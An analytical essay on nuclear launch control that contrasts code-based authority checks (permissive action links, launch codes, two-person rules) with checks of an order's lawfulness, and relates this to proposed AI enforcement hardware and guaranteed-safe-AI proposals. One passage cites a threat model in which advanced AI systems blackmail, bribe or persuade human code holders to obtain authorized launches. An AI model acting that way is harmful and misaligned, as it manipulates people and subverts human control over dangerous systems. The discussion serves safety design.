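# Authorizing Who Commands and Certifying What Is Commanded: Nuclear Use Control and AI Enforcement Hardware

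## Checking who gave a command and checking what it does

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters a prescribed code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit PALs to every US nuclear weapon in Europe, where allied troops, rogue officers or an advancing enemy might otherwise have got hold of a usable bomb. But a PAL cannot stop a catastrophic order that comes with the correct code. If the president mistakes a false alarm for an attack, or picks a target that the law of war protects, the PAL still unlocks, because it checks only the code and not the target or the reason for the strike.

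Some AI safety researchers want chips, drones or laboratory machines to do something harder, which is to carry out an action only after a test shows that the action itself is safe. Nuclear weapons seem like the natural precedent because they are the best-known machines that block a dangerous action until some condition is met, but how far the precedent applies depends on what the condition is.

An authority check tests whether a command comes from someone entitled to give it. A compliance check tests whether the commanded action satisfies a stated rule in the current circumstances. A cash machine performs both. It checks authority by asking for a PIN, and it checks compliance by refusing to pay out more than the account holds, even to the rightful owner. A permissive action link (PAL) performs only an authority check, and does so indirectly, because it verifies a code rather than the identity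 of the person giving the command.

The same holds further up the chain of command. The code on the president's card only confirms that the caller is the president, and is not "the nuclear codes" of popular accounts, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Overall, Knight-Boyle judges that the US system guards strongly against accidental and unauthorized launches. Preventing an illegal launch, or one based on a miscalculation, depends on people following procedure and the law and being willing to stand up to a president.

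### Authentic, valid, lawful, wise

People who call a launch order "legitimate" may mean any of four properties, and an order can have some without the others.

An order is authentic if it comes from the person it appears to come from and nobody has altered it on the way. In nuclear practice, an order is valid if it is in the correct form and authenticates as coming from the proper authority. The two usually go together, but a general who sends a launch order under his own name has sent an authentic order that is not valid. An order can also be valid but not authentic, at least in principle. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff removed his clothes and threw them away, along with the card that carried his codes. The FBI later recovered the card from a hospital trash can. Anyone else who found it would still have had to reach a command center and pass for the president.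 If he had succeeded, his order would have been valid, and nobody further down the chain could have told from the codes that it came from an impostor.

The crews also check only whether an order is valid. Miller, in *NTI Seminar*, summarizes a 2019 event at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Ashley Nicolas, a lawyer who spoke there, explained that service members verify that an order came from the president, but not that it is legal, before executing it. She thought they were unlikely to have the time, information, qualifications or authority to check its legality.

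An order is lawful if domestic law and the law of armed conflict permit it. The law of armed conflict requires, roughly, that a strike be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Under the US policy of sole authority, only the president can order nuclear use, and no one else needs to agree. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes military advisers as free to give counsel and then required to transmit and implement the order. Sole authority determines who decides but does not make every decision legal, an easily missed distinction that the law professor Jack Goldsmith points out in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, an essay of March 2026.

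Lawfulness also has to be checked differently from validity. A crew can check validity in seconds by comparing the code sent with the message, but no code shows that an order is lawful. Somebody has to work that out from facts and contested rules, and the person giving the order can supply a ready-made justification. Ghiotto (2025) discusses a hypothetical from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders a Navy SEAL team to kill a political rival, and shows how a president could claim constitutional or congressional authority even for that order. He considers the legal standard facing the officers who receive it too vague and too legalistic for them to apply. His example is not nuclear, but the same difficulty applies to nuclear orders.

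That leaves wisdom, by which I mean nothing grander than a sound decision given the stakes and what anyone could know at the time.

A president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, and self-defense is the strongest legal ground for a strike. If he retaliates and the warning was false, his order would be authentic, valid, and perhaps lawful given what he knew, but still disastrous. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but almost never absolute.

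A compliance check can test an order only against written rules. The law could supply those rules if someone can state it precisely enough. Declared policy could also supply them. The United States says it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests. Executive Functions treats this as a statement of intent with no binding legal force, so an order could breach the policy and still be lawful. A check can test whether an order is wise only where someone has turned part of that judgment into a rule, such as "never launch on the word of a single sensor".

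### The command that a lock lets through

When the stated rule is the law, commands fall into four cases. The table assumes that the code is still secret and that nobody has found a way around the lock.

| Command | Authorized? | Compliant? | Does a code-operated lock stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president orders a strike that the law permits | Yes | Yes | No |
| The president orders a strike that the law forbids | Yes | No | No |
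| An officer without release authority orders a strike that would be lawful if the president ordered it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief tries to set off a stolen bomb in a city | No | No | Yes |

The lock's results match the "authorized" column exactly and are unrelated to the "compliant" column. It would stop the thief even if he wanted to set off the bomb in an empty desert, so it is not screening for harm.

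The main difficulty is a command that is authorized but non-compliant. Better locks do not help with it, and the US system deliberately leaves it unaddressed. In a passage that Executive Functions quotes from their book *After Trump*, Goldsmith and Bob Bauer describe a command system that prioritizes authentication and speed and has no feature designed to check an irrational or impulsive president. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, is more reassuring. He told Knight-Boyle that an order out of the blue would prompt questions and a conference of advisers before any launch. He may be right, but he is describing a compliance check that officers perform, under no fixed rule, before the codes go out.

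### What each check needs to be given

The difference is easier to see in notation. An authority check takes two inputs, a message *m* and a credential *c*:

A(*m*, *c*) = yes, if *c* shows that *m* comes from someone entitled to send it.

A compliance check also needs the action *a*, the present state of the world *s*, a prediction *p* of what the action will bring about, and a rule *R*. The prediction comes from some model *M* of how actions change the world:

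*p* = M(*s*, *a*)

C(*a*, *s*, *p*, *R*) = yes, if *a*, *s* and *p* together satisfy *R*.

Hardware that is to check both permits the action only if A and C both come out as yes.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a proposal for controlling advanced AI, mentions a plane that will not fly into buildings. Suppose such a plane is flying at 200 meters per second towards a tower 3 kilometers away. The pilot's key is genuine, so A returns yes. For C, the action is "hold this course", the state is the plane's position and speed and a map, the model predicts a collision in 15 seconds, and the rule forbids collisions, so C returns no. Without the tower, both A and C would return yes.

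An authority check cannot replace a compliance check because A does not take the state of the world as an input. If the message and the credential stay the same while the world goes from peace to war, or a refugee camp moves next to the target, A must give the same answer, even though the right answer for C may have changed. PAL codes have grown from three or four digits to twelve, which makes an impostor far less likely to guess one but does nothing to stop an unlawful strike ordered by the president.

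One reasonable objection is that a valid order can carry the result of an earlier compliance check, because the message can name a plan that lawyers have already reviewed. Knight-Boyle describes lawyers taking part throughout the planning of the strike options that the president can choose from. That review has some value, but it does not check the present order, because it uses an old *s*, the circumstances planners imagined rather than those in which the president gives the order. Nicolas made the same point at the seminar that Miller summarizes, where she called the advance review "all theory" because the plans cannot anticipate the facts of a real crisis.

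The additional inputs also explain why engineers settled for authority checks first. For the cash machine, the state is a number in the bank's ledger, the model is subtraction, and the rule is that the balance can't fall below zero. For the proportionality of a nuclear strike, the state includes where the civilians are, the model has to forecast blast, fallout and the enemy's response, and the rule has to weigh lives against military advantage. An error in any of these can lead the check to approve a disproportionate strike with high confidence.

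### Machines that would check compliance

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that formalize the compliance check using three components. The world model, which corresponds to *M*, formally describes how actions change the world. The safety specification, which corresponds to *R*, states precisely which outcomes or actions are permitted. The verifier checks a proof that an action meets the specification under the world model, so any guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Enforcement hardware builds this check into the device that acts, such as a chip or a DNA synthesizer, which stays idle until the check succeeds. Tegmark and Omohundro call this use of secure hardware a provable contract.

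Tegmark and Omohundro use the label "provably compliant hardware" for devices that perform either check. Their examples include the plane that avoids buildings and a lock that opens only to the correct key. This is formally correct, since "the command must carry the right key" is a rule like any other, and an authority check is then a compliance check whose rule ignores the action and the world. For safety, however, the two checks are very different. Their suggestions for AI chips also include different kinds of check. A chip that runs only while a regulator keeps sending it digital tokens performs an authority check. A chip that works only inside a permitted area checks one fact about the world, its own location, and predicts nothing. Only a chip that requires a proof about what a program will do comes close to the full compliance check.

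Tegmark and Omohundro also include nuclear weapons on their list. They observe that the rules for launching a nuclear weapon are now written in complex classified manuals and that military personnel carry them out. They expect advanced AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail these people, and they propose provable contracts in secure hardware instead, "with precisely specified conditions enabling each possible action". This danger belongs largely in the second row of the table. An AI system that blackmails a code holder doesn't need to break the code, because the resulting command is authorized.

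So to work against that danger, their remedy has to be a compliance check, which needs a rule. They do not write the launch conditions, and they acknowledge that designing such contracts will take enormous work. Somebody would have to define "extreme circumstances", "vital interests" and "proportionate" in terms that a chip can evaluate, and then give the chip trustworthy information about whether a war has begun.

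## What nuclear codes verify, from the president to the weapon

The engineers who built the first PALs were solving a custody problem, so they never had to define "vital interests". By the end of the 1950s the United States had nuclear weapons across Europe, some loaded on aircraft with allied pilots. American inspectors who toured the bases found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of one such aircraft, ready to take off, and the only visible sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. They asked the sentry at a German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, but Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

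### Four reasons for a lock

In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying suitable devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands or on their way there, whether US or allied forces held them. He attached a memo of 29 May by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had priced five versions of the program. Kennedy chose the widest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and to finish in August 1964. The program took far longer. In 1974, during a dispute between two NATO members (apparently Greece and Turkey), the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the area still had no PALs.

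Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a permissive link, in rising order of technical difficulty: guarding against "an individual psychotic"; meeting the legal and political requirements of US control; preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in combat or during high tension; and making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Every item on the list concerns who controls the weapon. The people to keep out are a deranged individual, an ally acting without American consent, a unit acting without orders, and a thief. Wiesner named no target that the president should spare and no circumstances in which the president should hold back. By "legal" he meant that the United States must keep control of its own weapons. His review covered technology and cost, and he called the legal and political requirements "beyond the scope" of it.

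He also left open who would hold the code. He wrote that commanders could keep it at any level and, if circumstances demanded, give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready as it had been before the lock was fitted. A PAL therefore enforces whatever distribution of codes the commanders have chosen, without settling who has authority.

Accounts differ on how much the Americans worried about their own people. In *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin 2004), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has collected declassified material on PALs, argued that the threat was physical capture of the weapons, along with allied custody, and had nothing to do with US launch officers. Wiesner's list doesn't fully support this, since it includes unauthorized use by "our own" forces as well as allied ones. Bellovin's slides from two months later, *Permissive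 Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin 2004), include rogue or pressured American troops among the threats, but mark allies as the original motivation. That seems about right for weapons in Europe. Kennedy's order did not cover the missiles in silos in the United States.

The military resisted the locks at first because officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. According to Bellovin, the generals changed their minds because locks let them place small nuclear weapons close to the front line, where a Soviet advance might overrun them, without giving the Soviets a usable bomb.

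### Code in, circuit closed

The principle is simple, although the details remain secret. In a design that Agnew put forward in 1961, a small decoder sits deep inside the weapon, where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart. A cable connects the decoder to a socket near the surface, through which it receives a coded signal. The decoder checks whether this signal matches the one it is set to accept. A switch interrupts the arming circuits until the signals match, then completes them.

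In the notation of the previous section, an authority check took a message *m* and a credential *c*. A PAL needs even less than that. If *k* is the code that someone enters and *k*₀ the code stored in the weapon, then:

P(*k*) = arming circuits complete, if *k* = *k*₀; otherwise they stay open.

There is no message in the formula, let alone a target.

Designers improved the lock over the next decades. Open sources describe the main types roughly as follows.

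| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Mechanical; with four digits, two people can each know half |
| Category A | 4 digits (some accounts give 5) | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews plug in a portable device |
| Category B | Much like category A | For bombs; aircrew can operate it from some cockpits, and technicians can relock it or change the code |
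| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong entries disable the bomb |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, for different groups of weapons and different functions |
| Category F | 12 digits | Like category D, with a longer code |

The limit on wrong entries adds as much security as the extra digits. With unlimited tries at ten seconds each, a thief could run through all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock in a little over a day. If a six-digit lock allowed only ten tries (an illustrative number), his chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 100,000. With twelve digits, it would be 1 in 100 billion.

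Someone without the code would then do better to bypass the lock than to guess. On the earliest PALs, a skilled person could probably have wired past the switch, and designers put false markings on some of them to confuse anyone without the manual. In 1961, scientists at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, began working on a different approach, in which tampering ruins the weapon. Wiesner had said that protection against seizure would need something like this. One designer's standard was that bypassing a PAL should be about as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. In categories D and F, entering too many wrong codes or attempting a bypass disables the bomb until the factory rebuilds it.

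With the later models, one transmission can unlock a chosen group of weapons while the rest stay locked. Other codes disarm a weapon, test the lock, change the key, or give a convincing response in an exercise without unlocking anything. By some accounts, a code can also set the explosive yield. A modern code can therefore specify which weapons to unlock and perhaps their yield, but it contains no reason for using them, such as facts about what an enemy has done or a legal basis for the strike.

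A longer code would not fix this either. To be a good test of authority, a code has to be unpredictable, so its digits must be unrelated to anything an outsider might know. If they depended on whether an attack had happened or whether the target was military, a thief who knew those facts could guess the code more easily. The digits therefore have to be random, which means they carry no information about the strike.

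PALs do not protect every weapon. The Navy relied for decades on procedures, keys and large crews at sea, where capture was unlikely and communication slow, and did not add a coded control to its submarine missiles until 1997. On a B-1 bomber on alert, crews would unlock the PALs before takeoff, and a separate coded switch then prevented them from releasing the bombs until another code arrived. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, describes US controls as focused on preventing unauthorized use before the president gives authorization. After authorization, an unlocked PAL provides no further control.

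### Eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear codes is that for years the secret code for America's land-based missiles was 00000000. It comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of US launch procedures. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark: The Case of the Missing "Permissive Action Links"*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed in the 1960s about the technical locks on those missiles.

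Bellovin objected within months that Blair had mixed up two devices. A PAL is part of the bomb, whereas the Minuteman panel was a use control system, which governs the vehicle that carries the bomb. A PAL would still protect a warhead removed from its missile, but a launch control would not. The objection is correct, so Blair's story does not show that anyone set the locks inside warheads to zeros. Bellovin did not deny the zeros themselves, however. He said they did not surprise him, given how much the Pentagon feared that a lock might prevent a launch in wartime.

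In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that a code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) disputed this using the Air Force's own documents. The crew manual as of June 1973 said the code switches on the launch panel were to be at 00000000 under normal conditions. This alone proves little, because "normal conditions" could mean peacetime only. But the launch checklist also had no step for entering a code, and a crew member just turned a switch 45 degrees. The March 1978 manual has such a step, and Blair found no mention of unlock codes in any earlier edition back to 1962.

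Blair's strongest evidence is the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles. The command wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, and to do so safely it had to end the crew's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code" from the control center. From then on the code would arrive with the launch order. If the code had to be removed, the crews must have had it before, so on this evidence Blair is right on the main point, that until 1977 the crews had everything the panel required. He later told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that as a crewman he had worked out a way to launch his missiles without authorization. *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age*, Rosenbaum's 2011 article in Slate, puts the number of missiles at 200 in one place and 150 in another.

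With the code set to zeros, the panel still worked as designed. It compared the entry with the stored value, found a match and enabled the missiles. But the code was not secret, so a match did not show who had authorized the command. The 1977 change made the code a working check of authority.

### How the president came to be the right person

Someone must decide who is entitled to order the use of nuclear weapons before a code can distinguish that person from everyone else. In the United States, only the president is entitled to, a policy that predates locks on the weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would soon be ready. The Army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on the memo that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Knight-Boyle treats this as the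 first time anyone invoked the authority that presidents still hold.

Truman wanted sole authority over the bomb in order to keep it from being used. In 1948, with the military pressing for custody of the weapons, he said he did not propose to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks then, so anyone who held one could set it off, and the only way to control the decision was to keep the weapons in civilian hands. That September the National Security Council adopted the rule that the chief executive decides on atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required". The usual argument for sole authority today is nearly the opposite, that one person can respond to an attack faster than a committee.

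The group of people entitled to order nuclear use has since widened and narrowed again. From 1956 Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, at first for air defense and by 1959 in response to a major attack when they could not reach him in time. Until October 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of them had attacked. The last such delegation that Knight-Boyle identifies ended in 1992. These changes redefined who could give a valid order without requiring a new kind of lock, and a lock would have opened for a commander with delegated authority just as it would for the president.

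Kennedy himself seems to have found the arrangement odd. In December 1962, six months after he ordered the PALs, he told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's, and that he held the power for historical reasons.

### An order on its way down

**The decision conference.** If the president wants to use nuclear weapons, the officer in charge at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, sets up a secure conference call. The head of Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on his options, and other advisers join if they are reachable. The president can pick a prepared plan, ask for a new one, or do nothing.

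This stage involves the most discussion of an order's substance and the least formal verification. Lawyers have already reviewed the prepared plans, and anyone on the call can try to talk the president out of an order, but the procedure does not require him to satisfy them. Blair writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the defense secretary does not confirm the order, contrary to common belief. He also reports that in some exercises and real alerts none of the advisers joined the call, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. In some high-threat situations the briefing may last only 30 seconds.

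**The president's code.** After the president chooses a strike, the war room staff ask him to identify himself. He reads a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The National Security Agency generates a new code each day. If the code matches, the staff accept that the speaker is the president. The check takes a few seconds and does not depend on which strike he chose.

**The command center.** The war room turns the spoken order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted order to the forces that is reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the number of the strike plan, the time to launch, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step takes about a minute, while Blair estimates a couple of minutes.

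Every code in the message comes from the war room or one of its backups, and the president's own code is not passed on. As Blair points out, the crews who receive a matching code assume that the order began with the president. They have verified only that it came from a place that holds the right codes. The war room checks the president's code and the crew checks the war room's, but the crew has no way to repeat the first check. An impostor with Reagan's lost card would therefore have had to fool only the war room, and a group inside the war room could send an order without involving the president at all.

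**The missile crew.** In an underground control center, two officers receive the message. They open a safe that has two locks, since each officer can open only one, and take out a sealed card. They compare the codes on the card with those in the message. If the codes match, the officers know the order is valid.

Next they enter the strike plan number into the launch computer, which directs the missiles to their targets. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean, so this number determines where the warheads will fall. It is the only part of the message that describes the action. The officers must enter it correctly, but the procedure does not require them to judge whether the plan makes sense. Then they enter the unlock code, which the equipment checks, and turn their keys at the appointed time.

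**Submarines** take longer, about 15 minutes. The captain and his executive officer open a safe to get a key without which the missiles cannot fire, and the launch reportedly needs four officers. According to Blair, if a launch order arrived with no earlier increase in alert, the boats would surface to confirm it. An order to start a nuclear war during a calm period is suspicious because of its content, and a careful crew might well want to know what had happened, but the crew would be seeking confirmation that the order is valid.

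### Two keys and five crews

Films about nuclear war often show two officers turning two keys at once, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. This reflects the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. The Air Force requires each of the two to know the task well enough to spot an incorrect or unauthorized procedure by the other. Because this standard concerns procedure, it gives an officer nothing to detect when his partner follows every step of a valid order to destroy a protected target.

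The two-person rule is a strong safeguard against the danger it was meant for, the lone psychotic Wiesner worried about. If one officer in 10,000 would launch without orders given the chance, and if such people turn up independently, the chance that both officers in a capsule would do so is 1 in 100 million. The real figure must be higher, because one officer can threaten or persuade another, but the rule still greatly reduces the risk.

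If the same two officers receive a valid order that rests on a false alarm, both check the same message against the same card. If the codes match for one officer, they match for the other, so the second comparison protects only against a misreading. Both officers compute A(*m*, *c*) from the same *m* and the same *c*, and neither tests the content of the order. To do that, at least one of them would need an input that the other lacks, such as the radar picture or a description of the target.

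A squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five crews, and each crew's key turn counts as a vote. Knight-Boyle explains that two votes are enough to launch. This rule further guards against unauthorized use, because one crew cannot launch alone. It also means that two crews can launch the missiles even if the other three crews, six officers in all, refuse.

The launch fails only if at least four of the five crews refuse. Suppose each crew decides independently and has a 50 percent chance of refusing, which would be a very high rate. The chance of exactly four refusals is 5/32 and of five is 1/32, so the launch fails about 19 percent of the time. If each crew has a 10 percent chance of refusing, it fails about once in 2,200 attempts.

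The two-vote rule makes sense as an answer to the always/never requirement, which is that a nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. Requiring a second vote serves "never" because one crew can't launch alone. Requiring no more than two serves "always" because a launch can still proceed if an enemy strike or a broken cable cuts off the other crews. "Properly ordered" here means only that the order is valid. A voting system meant to judge whether the order was right would probably not let two crews overrule three.

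Strategic Command measures its own performance in the same terms. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of the command's testing rules, quotes the definition of this measure: the probability that crews will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed". A crew that stops to ask why it was given the order lowers the score, whatever its reason for asking.

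A second officer can sometimes act as a conscience, since a person, unlike a code, can always refuse to turn a key. But the launch officer has almost nothing to base a refusal on. Knight-Boyle notes that someone deep in a bunker would not know why the order was issued, or even whether an attack was under way.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Air Force Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam over several tours, was retraining as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He told Radiolab (2017) that his instructors said each launch officer would control more firepower than all the generals in all the wars of history. After one class he asked the teacher how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he had assumed that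 checks and balances existed to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

The Air Force pulled Hering out of the course. He appealed, and told a board of inquiry that he was not refusing to obey. He said his oath bound him to carry out lawful orders, and he wanted to know how he would recognize one. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". He answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge. After two years of appeals, he left the service one promotion short of lieutenant colonel and drove long-haul trucks. Decades later, he spoke to Slate of shame as well as conviction, but said he would ask the question again.

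The reply he got was harsh but described the job accurately. A launch officer had to compare codes, which didn't require him to judge the president's state of mind. The official defense is that an enemy must believe retaliation will follow an attack. If every crew first debated whether the order was right, the threat would be less credible and an attack might become more likely. This defense has some merit. A crew that refused a lawful order during a real attack would also be overruling an elected president based on a guess. But the argument supports only the claim that launch officers are the wrong people to judge an order, and doesn't show that anyone else has judged it.

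Hering had raised two problems that call for different remedies. A compliance check addresses whether an order is lawful, but the president's sanity is a fact about the sender, which US law treats as a question of authority. Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, a president who cannot do the job can lose his powers to the vice president, and his orders are then no longer valid. Miller reports that the two lawyers at the 2019 seminar thought this would take a good deal of time, possibly including votes in both houses of Congress. A launch takes minutes, and the president's card keeps working until the transfer is complete.

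Adding more to the message would not have helped either. The war room could fit a few characters meaning "attack confirmed" or "lawyers consulted" into the 150 characters, but that claim would have come from the same people as the order and been authenticated by the same codes. Hering could have confirmed that the claim was authentic, but to find out whether it was true, he would have needed a source of information other than the people giving the order.

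## Who judges whether a nuclear order is lawful

The official answer to Hering's question today is that others have already checked whether the order is lawful. General Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, gave this answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017. In a statement printed in the hearing record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), he wrote that nuclear crews must have complete confidence that others have enforced the highest legal standards, from the choice of targets to the president's command. As commander, he shared responsibility for raising and settling legal concerns on the crews' behalf with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior leaders.

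In the US system, people perform the compliance check, mostly long before any crisis. The launch equipment works the same way whether or not they performed it well.

### Lawyers at the planning stage

A strike option begins with the president's written guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this into more detailed instructions. Military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check each option against the law of armed conflict. Knight-Boyle explains that the finished options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in the briefcase known as the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too dense for quick decisions, so staff cut it down to a simpler list.

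Legal review of nuclear plans is compulsory. In a memorandum from the late 1990s, lawyers at US Strategic Command cite a Joint Chiefs instruction that requires a legal adviser to review all operational plans, including preplanned targets, and they say it makes no exception for nuclear weapons. The memorandum is one of ten documents that the command released under the Freedom of Information Act and that Hayes (2026) collects in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*.

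Another document in the collection, from 2015, illustrates what the lawyers ask. It treats a factory that helps the enemy's war effort only by paying taxes as normally civilian, and warns that American and allied experts dispute the legality of attacking it. Before anyone approved such a strike, intelligence staff would have to find out who owns the factory, how its loss would affect the economy, how it is connected to enemy operations, what military advantage destroying it would bring, and how much harm civilians would suffer. The documents are mostly guidance and teaching slides, though, so they are better evidence of what lawyers must ask than of what planners do with the answers.

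If the president wants an option that is not on the menu, Strategic Command can build one during the crisis, a process it calls adaptive planning. Lawyers and planners at the command, the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff still review the new plan, but they have less time than they had for the options already on the menu. People who have worked on such plans told Knight-Boyle that a strike with a few weapons can be ready fairly quickly, but that a crisis would leave no time to design one with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives.

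This review is part of the staff's procedure, and the president has the power to give the order without it. Miller cites Nicolas's point that no statute requires legal consultation before an order to use nuclear weapons.

### What the law asks of a strike

The lawyers apply three main tests, along with a ban on causing unnecessary suffering.

Military necessity allows only measures that international law does not forbid and that are indispensable for making the enemy submit as soon as possible. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, never at civilians. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A power station that supplies both a city and an air base may qualify, but planners must treat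 it as civilian if its military purpose is in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The United States holds that nuclear weapons are lawful in themselves and that these tests determine whether each use is lawful. The International Court of Justice found in its 1996 advisory opinion that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it did not rule out their use in an extreme case of self-defense.

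Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, told Knight-Boyle that, for example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million American civilians. He added that someone has to demonstrate to the lawyer that the strike would have that effect.

Suppose the lawyer approves the option and it goes into the black book. Some years later the warning screens show an attack, and the president picks that option. If the warning is false, the strike still kills 7 million people but saves nobody. The lawyer approved the strike only for the circumstances described in the plan, so somebody still has to establish that the actual circumstances match them. The definition of a military objective also requires this, since it refers to the circumstances at the time of the attack.

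If only lives are counted, the strike can be expected to save more than it takes once its chance of saving the 170 million exceeds about 4 percent (7 divided by 170). The requirement of a concrete and direct advantage ought to rule out a gamble like that, but it doesn't specify how sure that person must be. When Senator Todd Young asked at the 2017 hearing what standard an officer should apply, Brian McKeon, a former acting undersecretary of defense, knew of no strict one, and Kehler could not describe the standard off the top of his head. A 2018 briefing by Strategic Command's lawyers, which Hayes summarizes, calls the proportionality judgment "highly open-ended" and partly moral.

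Planners keep the options up to date. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, Weaver explained, they remove those silos from the plan. It is easiest to establish that an option matches the situation in a large missile attack on the United States, the case the system was built for. Kehler told the senators that commanders would then be working from a "playbook" that lawyers had already vetted. In a regional war that had grown beyond anyone's expectations, the playbook might contain nothing close to the situation at hand. For this reason, Kehler used to run exercises on scenarios outside the official planning guidance. He thought that before the attacks of September 2001 people had grown comfortable planning for what they expected.

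### The power to start a war

A strike can pass all of these tests and still be illegal because the president had no power to start the war. The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, and the two branches have never agreed on the boundary between these powers.

Miller reports that Mary DeRosa, the other lawyer at the 2019 seminar, distinguished three cases. If an enemy attacks with nuclear weapons, the president can respond in self-defense without asking Congress. If the attack is conventional, a nuclear response is "a little hazier", but self-defense would probably still cover it. A preemptive nuclear strike against a perceived threat is the clearest case for asking Congress first.

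McKeon took a similar view of a preventive war against North Korea, which the White House was then discussing in public. He distinguished it from a response to an imminent attack, such as when missiles are on their launchpads and there is good intelligence that the enemy means to fire them at the United States. In his view, merely having a nuclear weapon would not make a North Korean attack imminent.

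Lawyers in the executive branch use a looser test. They accept that the president may need Congress's approval for a "war", but generally take that word to mean prolonged and substantial fighting that exposes US troops to significant risk. Robert Eatinger, a former acting general counsel of the CIA, writes in The Cipher Brief that this test seems to come from wars fought with conventional weapons. A nuclear strike could kill a million people in an afternoon without exposing any American soldier to prolonged fighting. McKeon and DeRosa both thought the executive branch's reasoning could not extend to such a strike, but they do not decide the matter.

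Eatinger asks what officers should do if the president, without authorization from Congress, orders a nuclear attack on a hostile state that has a few nuclear weapons but has not attacked and is not preparing to. On one reading of the Constitution, he writes, the president would have no more authority to give this order than a private citizen. But presidents have used force many times without Congress's approval, their lawyers defend the practice, and the courts have not settled the question. Eatinger thinks it unlikely that any officer would refuse on this ground. A court could settle the question only after a case reached it, and he expects the judges to have been killed in a nuclear attack by then.

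An authority check alone can't settle whether a nuclear order is lawful, although the grocer comparison makes it sound as if it could. The code on the president's card matches whether or not Congress has voted, and the power to order a particular strike may depend on whether an attack is under way. Somebody has to judge that separately.

### When in doubt, obey

Members of the US military must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order can bring a dishonorable discharge and up to five years in confinement in peacetime, or the death penalty in wartime.

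Most orders arrive without proof that they are lawful, so military law presumes that they are. Eatinger explains that under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a service member may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is "patently illegal". The presumption does not protect someone who obeys an order knowing that it is illegal. An officer who refuses an order because he sincerely believes it is unlawful has committed a crime if a court later decides that it was lawful.

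At the hearing, Senator Marco Rubio's example of a patently illegal order was to go into a village full of civilians and kill everybody. A soldier could recognize that order as illegal, but a missile crew receives only the number of a strike plan and can't tell from it whether the strike is illegal. More senior officers can see the plan itself, but they have to judge contested questions about necessity, proportionality and war powers. Brookings, in a summary of a discussion held for a congressional study group, warns that when the law is this contested, even unlawful orders are unlikely to look manifestly illegal, and that nobody should rely on the exception for manifestly illegal orders alone as a safeguard.

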